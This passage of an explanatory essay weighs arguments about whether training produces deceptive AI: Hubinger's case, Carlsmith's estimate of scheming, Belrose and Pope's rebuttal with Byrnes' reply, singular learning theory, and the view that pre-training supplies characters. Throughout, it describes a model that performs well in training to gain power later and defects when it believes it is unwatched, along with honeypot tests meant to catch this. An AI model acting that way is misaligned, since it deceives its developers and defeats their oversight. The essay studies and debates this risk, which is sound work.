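Hubinger used double descent to support the fifth premise. Choosing the smallest network that fits the data resembles choosing the one that needs the least computation, and in the translation experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues, the smallest network that fit the data had the worst test loss. He concluded that developers would not favour models that need little computation, because they generalise badly. But well-tuned regularisation largely removes the peak in test loss, so the peak does not show that such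 models must generalise badly.

The third premise is also doubtful because it requires a goal to be a separate part that training can replace without changing the rest of the model. Hubinger himself called this separation a simplification and expected real models to be messier.

The argument assumes that similar training runs produce similar models. Hubinger cited grokking as evidence for this, because networks eventually learn the exact rule regardless of what they did earlier in training. But this is weak evidence about which goals a model will learn, because modular addition has one right answer, while the training data may not distinguish honest motives from deceptive ones.

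He also considered the opposite case, in which the outcome depends on the order of learning. Copies of BERT fine-tuned on the same data sometimes generalise very differently, and so do repeated runs of reinforcement learning. In this case, a model first learns rough substitutes for the developers' goal, such as moving right in a game where the coin is always on the right, and later comes to understand its training. Correcting every substitute would then take many steps, but turning one into a long-term goal would take few and would immediately give the model a reason to behave well.

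Hubinger guessed that pre-training alone would not lead to deception, because predicting text is a simple objective. He worried more about training for something as complicated as human approval.

### Counting possible goals

Carlsmith (2023) examined a related argument in a report on "scheming", his term for performing well in training in order to gain power later. According to the argument, many goals would give a model a reason to scheme, while only a few would make it behave well for its own sake. If training selects more or less at random among the goals that earn high reward, it will probably produce a schemer. Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for sufficiently sophisticated, goal-directed AIs trained by standard methods.

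Belrose and Pope (2024) replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks always overfit. In one experiment, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples out of 100 million possible pairs. Functions that fit those examples but fail on other pairs vastly outnumber those that generalise, yet the network generalised.

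Networks can also represent the bad solutions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks to fit the training set while doing no better than chance on new data. These networks were often close, in parameter space, to an ordinarily trained network that was 98.5 per cent accurate on new data.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility equal probability. Its results depend on how someone divides up the possibilities. For example, it gives any event a 50 per cent chance if the only options are that it happens or it doesn't.

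They also doubt that a model will contain a separate goal that explains its behaviour. In their view, "goal" is a label people give to a pattern of behaviour. They imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one with the lowest predicted risk of a malpractice lawsuit. If it searched through more plans, it would find ones that fool the risk classifier, such as cleaning the operating theatre for ever and never operating, but it would not start plotting against lawyers. They put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at 0.1 per cent or less.

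In a reply to the essay, Steven Byrnes objects that it counts functions when it should count parameter settings. A simple function fixes only a few bits and leaves the rest free, so many settings produce it. About one random setting in 1,000 will produce a function that requires 10 particular bits, compared with about one in a million for a function that requires 20. Counting settings therefore favours simple functions and correctly predicts that networks generalise. It could still favour schemers, because "pursue some goal and play along" is a short specification with many possible goals.

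Byrnes accepts that the extra computation a schemer needs is some evidence against scheming, and that current models may not be able to scheme in the way the argument assumes.

Another commenter cites an experiment by Langosco and colleagues on the coin game. An agent that had only seen the coin on the far right learned to go right and ignored the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of training episodes was enough to fix this, although many stranger rules would also have fitted those episodes.

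Belrose and Pope are right that counting goals equally is a bad method. But their evidence about overfitting can't rule out scheming, because a schemer would also do well on ordinary test data. Good test results show that training avoids solutions that fail on examples similar to the training data. They are much weaker evidence about solutions that behave differently only when a model believes it can act freely, and far too weak to support Belrose and Pope's figure of 0.1 per cent.

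### Which solutions take up the most room

There is some direct evidence that networks have a built-in bias toward simple functions. Hubinger describes work by Mingard and colleagues, who compared training by gradient descent with drawing random weights and keeping only those that performed well on the training data. The two methods had fairly similar probabilities of reaching a given solution, so most of the bias seems to come from how weights map to functions, and comparatively little from gradient descent.

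Wilson cites a similar result, in which guessing weights at random until the loss was low produced networks that generalised competitively. Simple functions take up more of the space of possible weights, so random guesses find them more often. These results are about what a network computes, and conclusions about how simple its goals are would need much more evidence.

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, makes the idea of room precise. For a model with one parameter w, the losses w² and w⁴ are both lowest at zero, but w² stays below 0.0001 over a range of width 0.02, while w⁴ does so over a range of width 0.2. With many parameters, the volume of parameter space where the loss is within ε of its minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ. The learning coefficient λ is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. A solution with a lower λ takes up more room and counts as simpler.

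The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which weighs every parameter setting by how well it explains n examples. Such a learner favours the kind of solution with the lowest value of

nL + λ ln n

where L is the average loss. A simpler solution can therefore beat a more accurate one. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that this is a problem for alignment, because human values are complex and many sets of training data may favour a simplistic and dangerous substitute.

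Suppose the behaviour developers want has a λ 10 higher than a substitute's, and predicts better by 3 nats on one example in 100,000. After a million examples, its advantage in fit is 30 nats and the penalty for its higher λ is 138, so the substitute is favoured. After 100 million examples, the advantage is 3,000 and the penalty is 184, so the wanted behaviour is favoured. But if the two never differ in training, the simpler one is favoured however much data there is.

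This version of Hubinger's argument is clearer, and it reveals two gaps. Nobody knows whether a deceptive model would have a lower λ than an honest one. Gradient descent also isn't a Bayesian learner, so it may settle on a solution that the formula ranks lower.

### Characters that pre-training supplies

In Hubinger's argument, training builds up a model's goal from rough substitutes. On a rival view, pre-training teaches a language model to imitate many kinds of character, and post-training makes one of them dominant. The "alignment prior" of Tice and colleagues is much the same idea. Belrose and Pope take a similar view, arguing that a model's apparent goals come from the behaviour in its training data.

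The character view does not guarantee a good result. Suppose a base model gives 90 per cent of its weight to a sincere assistant, 9 per cent to a careless one and 1 per cent to a schemer who acts sincere. Post-training can eliminate the careless assistant, but it can't separate the other two if they always give the same answers, so the schemer's share would rise to about 1.1 per cent. If pre-training had given the schemer ten times as much weight relative to the sincere assistant, the schemer's final share would be 10 per cent.

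The two views lead to different expectations:

| Change | If simplicity selects a new goal | If post-training selects a character |
|---|---|---|
| Different pre-training text about AIs | Little lasting effect | Different behaviour after the same post-training |
| A new name for the AI in the prompt | No effect, unless it suggests that nobody is watching | May bring out another character |
| Fine-tuning on one kind of bad advice | Mostly affects that kind of advice | Bad behaviour on other subjects too |
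| A more complicated training objective | More risk of deception | No particular effect |

Existing results mostly support the character view. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more under another name, and fine-tuning on harmful advice also affected behaviour on unrelated subjects. However, OpenAI found that documents about misaligned AIs did not make a model worse, which is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the view.

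None of this refutes Hubinger's argument, which is about models that fully understand their training and have long-term goals. He proposed looking for early cases with honeypots, situations in which a model seems to have a chance to act against its developers. If a model fails such a test and developers retrain it, Hubinger expects it to become more careful about when it defects. On the character view, the retraining should make it more honest even in situations unrelated to the test.
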